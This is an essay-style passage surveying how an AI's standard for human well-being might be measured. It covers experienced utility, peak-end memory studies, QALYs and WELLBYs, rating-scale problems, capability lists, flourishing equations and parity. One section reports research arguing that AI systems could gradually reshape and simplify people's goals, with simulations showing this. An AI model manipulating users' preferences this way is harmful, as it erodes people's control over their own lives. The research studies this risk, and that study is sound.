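Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, returned to Edgeworth's idea and worked out what someone has to accept in order to add up pleasure in this way. They call the pleasantness of a moment its instant utility, *u*(*t*), with zero for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A profile lists the instant utility at every point in an episode. They propose three axioms for a profile's total utility:

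1. Adding a stretch of neutral time to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of a profile with a part that has higher total utility raises the total for the whole.

Given a technical condition of continuity, they prove that these axioms hold exactly when the following integral puts all profiles in the right order:

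Total utility = ∫ *g*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

The function *g* never decreases, and *g*(0) = 0. It is needed because instant utility may be only ordinal, so that 6 is better than 3 but not necessarily twice as good. The theorem alone doesn't determine how much better one level is than another, so someone has to judge how much time at one level makes up for time at another. For example, if three hours at level 4 are exactly as good as one hour at level 9, then *g*(9) must be three times *g*(4).

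A fourth axiom removes the need for *g*. It requires that raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time doesn't change their ranking. Together with the first two axioms, it implies that total utility is the area under the curve, as Edgeworth proposed.

Kahneman and colleagues call the third axiom the crucial one. It implies that the value of an afternoon doesn't depend on the morning before it. They admit that this is false of activities, since someone who played tennis all morning may prefer a book to a long walk in the afternoon. They answer that her tiredness already affects how the walk feels, so the meter will record that effect.

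That works for tiredness, but the shape of a life is harder to handle. Suppose one woman's life rises steadily from misery to joy, and another's contains the same moments in reverse. Both lives have the same total utility, because the integral doesn't depend on the order of moments. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) finds philosophical problems both in treating periods separately and in time neutrality, the assumption that an hour of a given feeling counts the same whenever it happens. One advantage of time neutrality is that it stops an evaluator from favouring habits that feel good now but do a great deal of harm later.

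Adding up moments also lets a very long life outscore a much happier short one. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster that feels only the faintest pleasure but can live as long as you like. If Haydn's 77 years average 80 on some scale of feeling and the oyster's average 0.1, the oyster's total passes his after 61,600 years. Most people would still choose Haydn's life, which means rejecting the sum as the measure of how good a life is.

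### What people remember

People have no moment-by-moment record of their pleasure and pain, so they usually judge an experience by how they remember it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether these memories agree with the sum of what people felt at each moment. In a short trial, 32 male students each held one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter warmed the water to about 15 °C. Most of them found the warmer water less painful, though it still hurt. They rated their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14, and afterwards chose which trial to repeat.

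The long trial included all the pain of the short one plus another half-minute, yet 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat it. Of the 21 whose pain clearly eased in the extra time, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the pain scale, 24 of 37 chose the long trial. On average the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when they chose.

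The psychologists explain this by the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its final one, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. In an earlier experiment, people judged episodes from someone else's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. They thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series has the higher sum, 19 against 15, but its peak and end average 6, against 8 for the first.

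*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports an experiment with 682 hospital patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, when it hurt relatively little. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53 percent of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history and findings.

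However, the trial doesn't show a clear conflict between memory and the sum. Patients in the extended group averaged 3.5 on the pain scale for 27.6 minutes, and the others averaged 3.7 for 26.8 minutes. Multiplying average pain by minutes gives about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the others, so the two groups went through roughly the same total pain. The cold-water experiment is much better evidence, because each student had both experiences and one contained the other.

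People's memories of an experience also reflect more than its peak and end. In the colonoscopy trial, patients' later ratings correlated more closely with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or their final pain (0.33). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found a large peak-end effect, but the overall average had a comparable effect. Duration had far less influence, with a correlation of only 0.10 in the colonoscopy trial. Total pain is average pain multiplied by duration, so it can't be calculated from these ratings alone.

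Similar effects appear outside the laboratory. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) compared 131,575 momentary ratings from 1,889 people with the same people's later judgements. Peaks and endings had too much influence on the later judgements, though how much depended on the wording of the question. But not every gap between momentary and later ratings is an error of memory. In *The “Memory-Experience Gap” for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, 399 people rated their feelings over various periods. They rated both good and bad feelings higher for a whole week than for its days on average. Yet when they rated each day again at the end of the week, their scores were lower than at the time. The length of the period being rated seems to affect the scores by itself.

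### Experience or memory?

A standard for an AI must specify which of the two counts. Kahneman and colleagues describe a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the last shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. A standard based on memory would give his pain no weight. An AI that followed it could also replace an anaesthetic with a drug that only stops patients from remembering the operation.

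Experience is therefore a better guide than memory to how bad a pain is. Memories still matter, because people experience them too. Someone who enjoys telling stories about a safari for years has gained more from it than two good weeks, and a patient who avoids cancer screening because of a bad memory may suffer for it later. The sum already includes these effects as later moments, so it doesn't need a separate memory score.

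The students' preference for more pain also looks like a mistake by their own standards. When people see the pain profiles of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always choose the short one. But this doesn't settle how to judge a whole life. A woman who looks back on years of hard work and calls them worthwhile may remember the discomfort accurately and think something else mattered more. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by applying their theory only where a separate value judgement has established that pleasure and pain are what should count.

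### Measures in use

Many health services use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, to compare treatments as different as a hip replacement and a cancer drug. Health economists value a state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, then multiply that value by the years spent in that state. Ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs.

A common questionnaire, the EQ-5D, describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. With five levels for each, it distinguishes 3,125 states. To value a state, researchers might ask members of the public to choose between ten years in it and a shorter time in full health. If someone finds seven healthy years just as good, her value for the state is 0.7. Alternatively, researchers ask her to choose between living in the state for certain and a gamble that results in either full health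 or immediate death. Her value is the chance of full health at which she finds the two options equally good. Researchers value a sample of states in these ways and estimate the rest statistically. States that people consider worse than death get negative values.

Multiplying by years works only if people would give up the same share of their remaining life whatever its length. A man who would trade three years out of ten to be rid of a disability might refuse to give up any of his last six months. QALYs also leave out friendship, freedom and everything else that isn't counted as health. Brock (1989) argues in *Quality of Life Measures in Health Care and Medical Ethics* that even within health, the importance of a function depends on a person's aims and plans. A stiff finger is a bigger loss to a pianist than to a singer, but a score averaged across the general public is the same for both.

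Brock also distinguishes how much a change improves someone's life from how morally urgent it is. Raising a person's mobility from 25 percent below normal to normal may improve her life about as much as raising it from normal to 25 percent above, but many people would give the first change priority. A QALY total does not reflect that difference unless someone adds a rule for it.

The World Health Organization's short quality-of-life questionnaire, the WHOQOL-BREF, covers more of life. Its 26 questions, each answered on a five-point scale, deal with physical health, psychological state, social relationships and surroundings, including money, safety and transport. It gives a separate score for each of the four areas and no total, which avoids having to decide how much weight to give friendship against bad housing. Without a total, though, an AI can't use the questionnaire to rank two lives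 when each does better in a different area.

When people rate their satisfaction with their life overall, each person decides how much the different parts of her life count. Surveys use a scale from 0 for not at all satisfied to 10 for completely satisfied. One point on this scale for one person for one year is a WELLBY, short for well-being-adjusted life year. In 2021, UK Treasury guidance recommended valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices when comparing public projects.

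An article summarized on the psychology blog Replication Index objects to merging life satisfaction with measures of good and bad feeling. People judge their satisfaction by their own criteria, whereas a measure of feeling assumes the hedonist's view that a good life is one that feels good. An ambitious scientist might be satisfied with a life of stress, and someone in a comfortable job might feel fine most days but wish she had done something else. A satisfaction score may omit much of how each of them feels, and a score for feeling omits what they think of their lives.

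WELLBYs are hard to use for comparing lives of different lengths, because nobody has established the neutral score, at which an extra year is neither good nor bad. If it is 0, 20 years at 4 give 80 WELLBYs and 10 years at 7 give 70, so the longer life is better. If it is 2, the totals are 40 and 50, and the shorter life is better. Kahneman and colleagues need a true zero for the same reason. They think people can recognise a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, much as they recognise water that is neither hot nor cold, but it is much less clear what a neutral life would be.

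### When the scale decides the answer

Averages and sums depend on the distances between scores. Suppose a woman can choose between two ways of spending three years and will rate each year 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the best. These scores represent only the order, so 0, 9 and 10 would represent it equally well.

| | Yearly scores | Average | Recoded scores | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied plan | 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 | 0, 10, 10 | 6.67 |
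| Steady plan | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 9, 9, 9 | 9 |

With the same answers, the varied plan comes out ahead on one coding and the steady plan on the other. If 2 is really almost as good as 3, two slightly better years don't make up for one terrible year. But recoding can't reverse every comparison. Scores of 2, 3, 3 beat 2, 2, 2 on any coding that keeps the categories in order, because none of the scores is lower and two are higher.

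In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang published a general version of this problem for comparisons between groups. They pointed out that even comparing survey answers by rank isn't reliable, because two people who both tick "very happy" may not be equally happy. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and estimating the curve's average and spread from the share of people who chose each answer.

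Suppose group A has an average of 1 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, while group B has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 1.4. The data fit equally well if real happiness is e^(*cX*), where *X* is the position on the original curve and *c* is any positive number. The average is then e^(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2), where μ is the old average and σ² the old variance. With *c* = 2, group A's average is e⁴, about 55, and group B's is e^4.4, about 81, so group B now has the higher average. Bond and Lang proved that if the two variances differ, some stretching of the top or bottom of the scale will always reverse the order. They also reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, using transformations they considered plausible.

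Their proof doesn't show whether people really use the scale so unevenly. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many well-known findings, such as the harm done by unemployment, either can't be reversed or could be reversed only if the scale were strongly distorted. In 2025, Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur ran a similar check on a large body of published results and found that recoding could in principle reverse many of them, though milder distortions could reverse fewer.

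Two other economists, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer, looked for evidence about the scale itself in the time people took to answer. People tend to answer more slowly the closer they are to the boundary between two categories, so response times give some idea of where they stand within a category. In 2023 they reported that the usual assumptions failed in some cases, but that the evidence broadly supported the conclusions researchers had drawn from them.

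In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald analysed about 700,000 observations from surveys that had followed people in three countries. The lower someone scored their satisfaction with a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a drop from 8 to 7 went with roughly the same rise in departures as a drop from 4 to 3. This suggests that the points on the scale are evenly spaced, provided that the chance of leaving rises evenly with unhappiness, which nobody has checked independently.

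These replies are good enough to defend much of happiness research, where the question is often whether an event makes life better or worse. But an AI that has to weigh one terrible year against two better ones needs to know how far apart the scores are. Reporting medians instead of averages, as some economists suggest, would not help, because the varied plan has a median of 3 however terrible its worst year is.

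### When people get used to things

A person's score can also recover after a disaster that permanently changes her life. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues compared lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents, and a control group on a happiness scale from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.0, the controls 3.8 and the accident victims about 3.0. Many readers were struck by how small the gap was between the victims and the controls. Later studies that followed people before and after they became disabled found more lasting drops in life satisfaction.

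When a person's score recovers, she may feel better because she has found new sources of enjoyment or stopped noticing the loss. Or she may have lowered her hopes, as Sen and Nussbaum feared. She may also feel as bad as before but use the scale differently, so that an 8 now means "good for someone in my condition". The score is the same in all three cases, but an AI should respond differently to each.

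In 2025, the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik studied how people's use of the scale had changed. Americans' ratings of their lives had risen little since the 1950s, even though the country had become much richer. Older surveys had also asked people to rate their lives at an earlier time, and these answers suggested that people had gradually raised the standard for a high score. After correcting for this, Prati and Senik found a substantial increase in well-being. But the correction relies on people's memories of how satisfied they used to be, and the two had previously found that happy people tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved.

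Adaptation raises the question of whose ratings QALYs should use. Patients usually rate their own condition higher than members of the public do when they imagine it. Kahneman and colleagues think the public rates paralysis too low because people judge the years of living with it by the tragedy of becoming paralysed. Patients know what the condition is like, but they may have forgotten what they lost or stopped hoping to get it back.

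A health service that uses patients' valuations of a disability instead of the public's may have less reason to pay for cures and more reason to extend disabled people's lives. Suppose the public values a year with a disability at 0.5 QALYs and patients value it at 0.8. Curing the disability for ten years then gains 5 QALYs by the public's figure but only 2 by the patients'. Keeping a disabled patient alive for ten years gains 5 QALYs by the public's figure and 8 by the patients'.

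### Comparing one person with another

If an AI has to choose between helping Ana and helping Ben, it must also know whether a point on her quality-of-life scale is worth as much as a point on his. The AI can't learn this from their choices, because a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function still represents the same preferences if you multiply all its values by any positive number. Ana's scores could be 100 times larger without any change in what she would choose.

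Edgeworth proposed measuring everyone's pleasure in a natural unit, the smallest increase a person can notice, which he took to have the same value for everyone. He admitted that this was an axiom he couldn't prove. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he drew on psychophysics and evolutionary biology to model individuals with differing capacities for pleasure. If Ana can tell apart 100 steps between neutral and bliss and Ben only 50, her bliss counts for twice as much as his. An AI that used this unit would have a reason to give more to people who are better at enjoying things. It could instead set everyone's worst state to 0 and best to 1, but then a person with very mild emotions would have the same claim as one who feels everything intensely. Choosing either rule requires a moral judgment about whose feelings count for more.

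There is some evidence that people's feelings are roughly comparable. Kahneman and colleagues report that when an observer estimated the pain of 53 colonoscopy patients minute by minute, the average of the peak and final estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. If everyone had a private scale, the observer's estimates should have matched the ratings much less closely. However, a stoical patient may show and report less pain than one who cries out, even if he feels just as much. The observer's estimate would then match the patient's rating, but both would understate his pain relative to other patients'.

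Researchers can partly correct for differences in how people use scales. In 2023 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave more than 3,000 people questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how to rate the life of an imaginary person. Some people gave consistently higher numbers than others, and these habits varied with their background. Some standard results changed when the economists corrected for these habits. Researchers can use this method to identify who tends to give high numbers, but not to tell whether two people who rate the imaginary life identically feel the same about their own.

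Brock makes a more modest proposal, based on an idea of Amartya Sen's. He treats the components of a good life as separate dimensions and compares people on the ones they share. If Ana has less pain, better mobility and more control over her life than Ben, we can say she is better off on those dimensions without a common unit of happiness. If she has less pain but he has more control, their lives may be only partly comparable. Doctors can often work with partial comparisons, but a utility function has to assign a number to each life.

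### Predicting well-being

Developers can train a model to predict what people would say instead of asking them. For *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues collected human rankings of how pleasant 26,670 short videos were to watch. They then trained models to give each video a continuous well-being score that fitted the rankings. In a second dataset of about 61,000 videos, viewers picked from 27 emotions to describe their reactions. The researchers warn that their annotators may not represent different cultures, and they discourage using the data in deployed systems.

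A model of this kind also has the scale problem. Rankings show which of two videos people found more pleasant but not by how much, so its designers have to assume how far apart the scores should be. They often assume that the more reliably people prefer one item to another, the larger the gap between their scores. This would score a slightly larger prize far above a slightly smaller one, because nearly everyone prefers it, even though the difference in pleasure is tiny.

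Predictions about whole lives need more improvement. In 2025 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave four large language models profiles of about 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. The models' predictions reflected familiar patterns, such as the links between life satisfaction and both health and income, but were less accurate than those of ordinary statistical methods. Their errors were largest for countries poorly represented in the data used to train such models.

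Timing also makes it difficult to use such predictions to steer a system. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out that well-being changes slowly while AI systems are optimised in fast cycles, and that it is hard to trace a change in someone's well-being to one feature of a system. A video service can measure within minutes whether a recommendation kept someone watching. It may take years to find out whether a thousand recommendations improved that person's life, and by then a new job, a new home or a child may also have affected it.

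## What would the standard have to include?

The simplest standard would measure only valence, which is how good or bad a person's experiences feel. If hedonists are right, that standard would be complete, because friendship, health and freedom matter only for the feelings they produce.

### Is good experience enough?

Hedonists can explain why people will probably say that friendship matters for its comfort, company and laughter, but may have nothing to add when asked why it is good to feel comforted. They can also explain why a planet full of cathedrals and libraries doesn't seem good for anyone if nobody is alive to see them. And they can compare a warm bath with a doctorate without a separate rule for each.

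If only valence counts, the best future is one in which machines have rearranged all available matter to produce as much pleasure per kilogram as physics allows. Some hedonists accept this conclusion and call such matter hedonium.

Most people recoil from this, but its defenders think these people confuse value with its usual signs. Someone who has only ever handled £5 notes will pick the thicker of two bundles, even when the thinner one consists of fifties. Similarly, the defenders argue, people want variety because monotony normally bores them. A man who spends his life looking at a blank wall in constant bliss is not bored, so anyone who thinks he needs a change of scene has counted the pleasure of novelty twice. The defenders think the preference for human beings is a similar mistake, because we would still care how our descendants felt if they slowly evolved into another species.

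The argument assumes that only experiences matter, which its opponents reject. Suppose two men are equally happy in their marriages, but the wife of one despises him and has deceived him for 40 years. Anyone who thinks his life has gone worse denies the premise. Even if only experiences matter, their order may matter too, so the value of a life may not be the sum of the values of its experiences. Hedonists may also be guilty of the confusion they attribute to their opponents. Evolution gave animals pleasure as a sign that they were doing something useful for survival, so perhaps hedonists have mistaken the sign for what it indicates.

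Robert Nozick gave the best-known objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined scientists offering to connect you for life to a machine that would give you any experiences you chose. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you wouldn't remember that you were floating in a tank. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that nobody manufactured.

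Most people do refuse the machine, including 84 percent in a study that Dan Weijers published in 2014. But Felipe De Brigard had already suspected that people refuse partly because they are attached to the life they know. In a study published in 2010, he asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. If they would wake up as prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 percent chose to stay connected. If they knew only that their real life was very different, about half stayed. Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his time in a machine, and opinions divided roughly evenly. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that about three in ten people would accept the machine, while around half would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences.

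These answers weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it. Some refusals come from distrust of machines or attachment to the familiar, and neither shows what makes a life good. A mother might also stay out for her children's sake while believing she would be better off inside. But if people cared only about how life feels, hardly anyone would leave a pleasant machine for an unknown reality, and about half say they would. A standard that counted only experience would therefore override the judgement of many of the people it was meant to serve. A standard that also gave some weight to reality could still allow the others to choose the machine.

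### Real opportunities

In a 1979 lecture, Amartya Sen argued that neither a person's income nor her satisfaction shows how well she lives. A wheelchair user may need far more money than her neighbour to get across town, and satisfaction adapts to hardship. Sen proposed a broader standard, which compares what people are able to do and be. In his terms, being well fed, moving around and taking part in community life are "functionings", and a "capability" is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning that a person has reason to value.

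He expressed this mathematically in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Let *X* contain every bundle of goods that a person could obtain, and let *c* turn goods into useful characteristics, as a bicycle provides transport. Let *F* contain all the ways in which she can convert those characteristics into a way of living. Her capability set is then

Q = { f( c(*x*) ) : *x* in X, *f* in F }

*F* depends on her body, the roads and the law, so two people with identical bicycles can have different sets.

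The formula doesn't specify how good a set of possible lives is. A man who fasts and a man who starves both go without food, but only the man who fasts could have eaten. An AI that looked only at how each man lives would miss the difference. If it looked only at the best life in each set, it could remove all the other options without lowering anyone's score. Counting the options avoids this, but then the AI has to estimate what a person could have done, which is much harder to observe than what she did.

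### Three lists

Sen declined to give a fixed list of capabilities, because he thinks the choice depends on the purpose and on public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed ten. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, divides flourishing into five domains and adds financial stability as a sixth. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026), by two researchers from the same programme and a co-author from the consultancy WTW, proposes six "Flourishing Metrics", intended partly for judging AI systems. The metrics combine surveys with records such as sickness absence and air quality.

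| What the item covers | Nussbaum | VanderWeele | Ruan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | Life | No separate domain | Indicator of physical well-being |
| Health | Bodily health | Mental and physical health | Physical and emotional well-being |
| Safety from violence | Bodily integrity | Part of material stability | Indicator of physical well-being |
| Learning and imagination | Senses, imagination and thought | None | None |
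| Feelings | Emotions | Happiness and life satisfaction | Emotional well-being |
| Planning one's own life | Practical reason | None | No separate dimension |
| Meaning | Part of practical reason | Meaning and purpose | Spiritual well-being |
| Moral character | None | Character and virtue | Part of spiritual well-being |
| Relationships | Affiliation | Close social relationships | Relational well-being |
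| Nature | Other species | None | Planetary well-being |
| Play | Play | None | None |
| Money, work and politics | Control over one's environment | Financial and material stability | Financial well-being; civic life under relational |

Nussbaum defends her list by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She thinks people of different religions could accept the list as a basis for constitutions, and she wants governments to bring everyone up to a minimum on every item. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes VanderWeele's two tests for a domain: nearly everyone wants it, and people want it for its own sake. Financial stability fails the second test, but he includes it as a means of sustaining the other domains. Ruan and colleagues looked for domains that recur in existing accounts, then added the state of the planet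 because a person's surroundings affect her life and also matter in themselves.

The lists differ in what they count and how they measure it. Nussbaum counts opportunities, so a woman who could vote but doesn't still fully meets the requirement for political participation. VanderWeele asks people to rate their own lives, so his scores can rise when someone merely lowers her hopes. He also counts good character as part of a flourishing life, whereas Nussbaum, who is writing principles for governments, doesn't ask citizens to be virtuous. Ruan and colleagues give money the same formal status as health, although they agree that it is mainly a means. If extra income improves someone's health, her score rises once for the income and again for the health.

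Popularity can't settle these disputes. Ruan and colleagues defend VanderWeele's domains by pointing to international surveys in which people in nearly every culture valued them. They draw on the Global Flourishing Study, which follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries. These surveys are good evidence that the domains belong on the list. But people can agree that health and friendship both matter while disagreeing about how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and a survey that asks about a fixed set of domains is a poor way to discover missing ones. Neither of the two newer lists includes learning or play, so an AI that followed them would value a child's imagination only for its effect on her mood, health or relationships.

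### A formal model of flourishing

Ruan and colleagues go further than most researchers in this field by writing their proposal as equations. They describe each person *i* by six scores, the Flourishing State Vector, and combine them into one level of flourishing:

Fᵢ = f(PWᵢ, EWᵢ, FWᵢ, RWᵢ, SWᵢ, PLWᵢ)

The letters stand for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They then add up the population, with a weight ωᵢ for each person so that a society can give more importance to people who are worse off:

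F = Σ ωᵢFᵢ

An "expanded form" replaces the people with the six dimensions:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

Here the six weights sum to 1 and represent society's priorities.

The second version of F doesn't follow from the first. ω stands for the importance of a person in one and the importance of a dimension in the other. The two versions agree only if *f* is a weighted sum with the same weights for everybody, which rules out cases like Brock's pianist and singer. A weighted sum also allows a gain in any dimension to make up for a loss in any other. With a weight of 0.2 on finances and 0.1 on relationships, a gain of 10 points in finances outweighs a loss of 19 points in relationships.

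They adapt return on investment to judge whether a project was worth its cost:

Return on Flourishing = (Fₜ₊₁ − Fₜ) / Cₜ

Ruan and colleagues say evaluators should compare a programme's results with what would have happened without it, but their formula compares only flourishing before and after. Suppose a programme costs £2 million and flourishing rises from 60 to 63 while it runs. The formula gives a return of 1.5 points per million pounds. If flourishing would have risen to 62 anyway, the programme contributed only one point and the true return is 0.5. A ratio can also favour small projects, since a scheme that gains one point for £100,000 has a higher return than one that gains 20 points for £4 million.

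They propose building flourishing into an AI's objective by having it maximise R = αΠ + βF, where Π is a conventional goal such as profit or efficiency and F is flourishing. They want β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim, but they don't say what should happen to α. If Π is profit in pounds and F runs from 0 to 100, profit could still account for almost all of R when β equals 1.

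They know that adding up dimensions is dangerous, and they propose five conditions for approving or expanding the use of an AI system:

1. Its Return on Flourishing is positive, compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension falls below a level agreed in advance.
3. No group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
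5. It does at least as well as the practical alternatives.

They illustrate the conditions with an imaginary company that introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers report less autonomy, security and meaning in their work. In an ordinary business case, this would count as a success. Under the five conditions, the company would have to redesign the system, for example by guaranteeing retraining and leaving real decisions to staff.

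The conditions are the most useful part of the proposal, but they don't appear in R, so an AI trained to maximise R would have no reason to respect them unless its designers added them as constraints. Ruan and colleagues reject using the framework as a ready-made reward function. They say that nobody has calibrated its weights or tested it in a field trial or randomised study. For now, it is a checklist for committees, with equations that show which numbers someone still has to choose.

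### Sums, minimums and partial rankings

Suppose researchers score two lives from 0 to 10 on three components of quality of life. Nora is healthy and loved, but her family makes every decision for her. Omar does moderately well on all three.

| | Health | Relationships | Self-direction | Equal-weight average | Minimum of 4 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | Fails |
| Omar | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Passes |

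If lives are ranked by their average score, Nora's is better. If every component must reach 4, only Omar's life is acceptable. If one life counts as better only when it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one, neither life ranks above the other, because Nora scores higher on two components and Omar scores higher on the third.

Minimum levels stop an AI from sacrificing one person's freedom to raise averages, but they treat almost indistinguishable scores very differently, since 3.9 fails and 4.0 passes. If reaching the minimum takes absolute priority, an AI might devote all its resources to moving one person from 3.9 to 4.0 while millions of others gain nothing. A compromise is to use the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of a person's three scores, which gives Nora about 5.5 and Omar 6. Nora's low score pulls her result down more than it would in an ordinary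 average, though enough health and affection could still outweigh it.

A partial ranking can be more informative if people agree on a range of weights. If self-direction has weight *w* and the other two components share the rest equally, Nora's total is 9 − 7*w*. Omar's is always 6, so Nora ranks higher whenever *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If everyone thinks the weight should lie between 0.2 and 0.4, they can rank Nora's life higher without agreeing on an exact figure. If some favour 0.5, the two lives remain unranked.

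### Goods on a par

So far the gap in the ranking comes from disagreement about weights, but the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a gap can remain even for one person who knows everything relevant. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she asks who was more creative, Mozart or Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they aren't equally creative either, because a slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't clearly surpass Michelangelo. Many philosophers conclude that the two are incomparable.

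Chang disagrees. She imagines Talentlessi, a terrible sculptor who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and a series of sculptors who improve in tiny steps from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She argues that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor, a tiny improvement in the same kind of talent can't make him incomparable with the next, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, she concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

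The claim about tiny steps is the weak point, since a series of small changes can also turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap. John Broome thinks comparisons like the one between two careers involve vagueness, so it is indeterminate which is better. An AI faces much the same difficulty on either view, because a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes and so can't represent the careers as on a par or leave their order indeterminate.

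A designer could instead give the AI a set of weightings and let it prefer one life to another only when all of them agree. If the set gives self-direction weights from 0.3 to 0.5, the AI can't rank Nora's life against Omar's. Raising her self-direction from 2 to 2.1 improves her life under every weighting, but the AI still can't rank it against his, which is the pattern Chang describes. The AI therefore no longer has a best option in every situation and needs some other way to decide. When the choice is between two good lives for one person, the obvious way is to ask her. Chang thinks a person can commit herself to one of two such options and so give herself reasons she didn't have before, and nobody else can do that for her.

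### Agency

Ruan and colleagues include agency in their general description of flourishing and list its loss among the warning signs of a badly aimed AI. But agency is not one of their six dimensions. It appears within them only as "moral agency", one indicator of spiritual well-being. An AI that maximised their weighted sum could therefore plan people's lives for them as long as it kept them healthy, solvent and content.

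Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that agency needs its own term in an AI's objective. They worry even about systems that do exactly what people want, because over time the easiest way to satisfy people may be to make their wants simpler and more predictable. People might not notice, because they can feel in control without being in control. In their simulations, an AI drastically changed people's goals and values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

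They define a person's agency at time *t* as the total value of the goals open to her:

Fₜ = Σ f(gᵢ,ₜ)

Each *g* is one of a person's goals, and *f* rates it by how much it would add to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. An AI could raise the total by improving one goal enormously while destroying another. To prevent this, the formula includes a penalty factor, ζ, which multiplies the value of any goal that an action has made worse.

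As written, the penalty has no effect in the worst cases, where a plan destroys a goal completely. Suppose a woman has three goals worth 10 each, and an AI's plan would raise one to 25 and destroy another. Her total rises from 30 to 35. The destroyed goal is worth 0, and 0 times any penalty factor is still 0, so the plan looks like an improvement. The designers could fix this by subtracting the lost value a second time. The plan would then score 25, which is lower than the 30 for doing nothing.

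Mitelut and colleagues want the AI to maximise the sum of how highly people would rate its action and how much agency the action leaves to everyone it affects. Because an AI can't know most people's goals, they suggest that it check its actions against basic human rights instead. Their definition of agency counts only goals that promote well-being, so a person's freedom to make a choice that is bad for them adds nothing. Anyone who values self-direction for its own sake would want to give that freedom some weight too.

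### Can flourishing be one reward?

Laukkonen and colleagues reject a single objective partly because they want people to direct their own lives, and partly because the components of a good life often conflict and people trade them off differently depending on their culture, age and circumstances. What helps a child flourish may not help an adult. Good lives can also include struggle, moral conflict and even suffering, so an AI that optimised a proxy such as happiness or productivity could distort the good life it was supposed to promote. Laukkonen and colleagues draw on pleasure, desire, objective goods and virtue, and want systems that can represent several conceptions of the good and reason about the trade-offs between them.

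Some of this argument applies only to crude rewards. A utility function can take a person's age and culture as inputs and weight each case differently. It can also score whole lives, so that a hard apprenticeship counts in favour of a life because of what came later. The argument is more convincing when people disagree about fundamental values. If one community puts individual freedom first and another puts duty to family first, a formula that ranks every outcome has to favour one of them or impose a compromise. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that developers can't avoid such choices, and want many institutions and communities to share in them.

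Their proposal could be called paternalistic, as they acknowledge. A system that promotes flourishing may contain hidden assumptions about how people should live, push its users towards them, and present the pressure as kindness. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) similarly ask in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* who decides what goes on any list of objective goods, and whether they may disregard someone whose preferences don't match it. They advise developers not to impose a universal conception of well-being.

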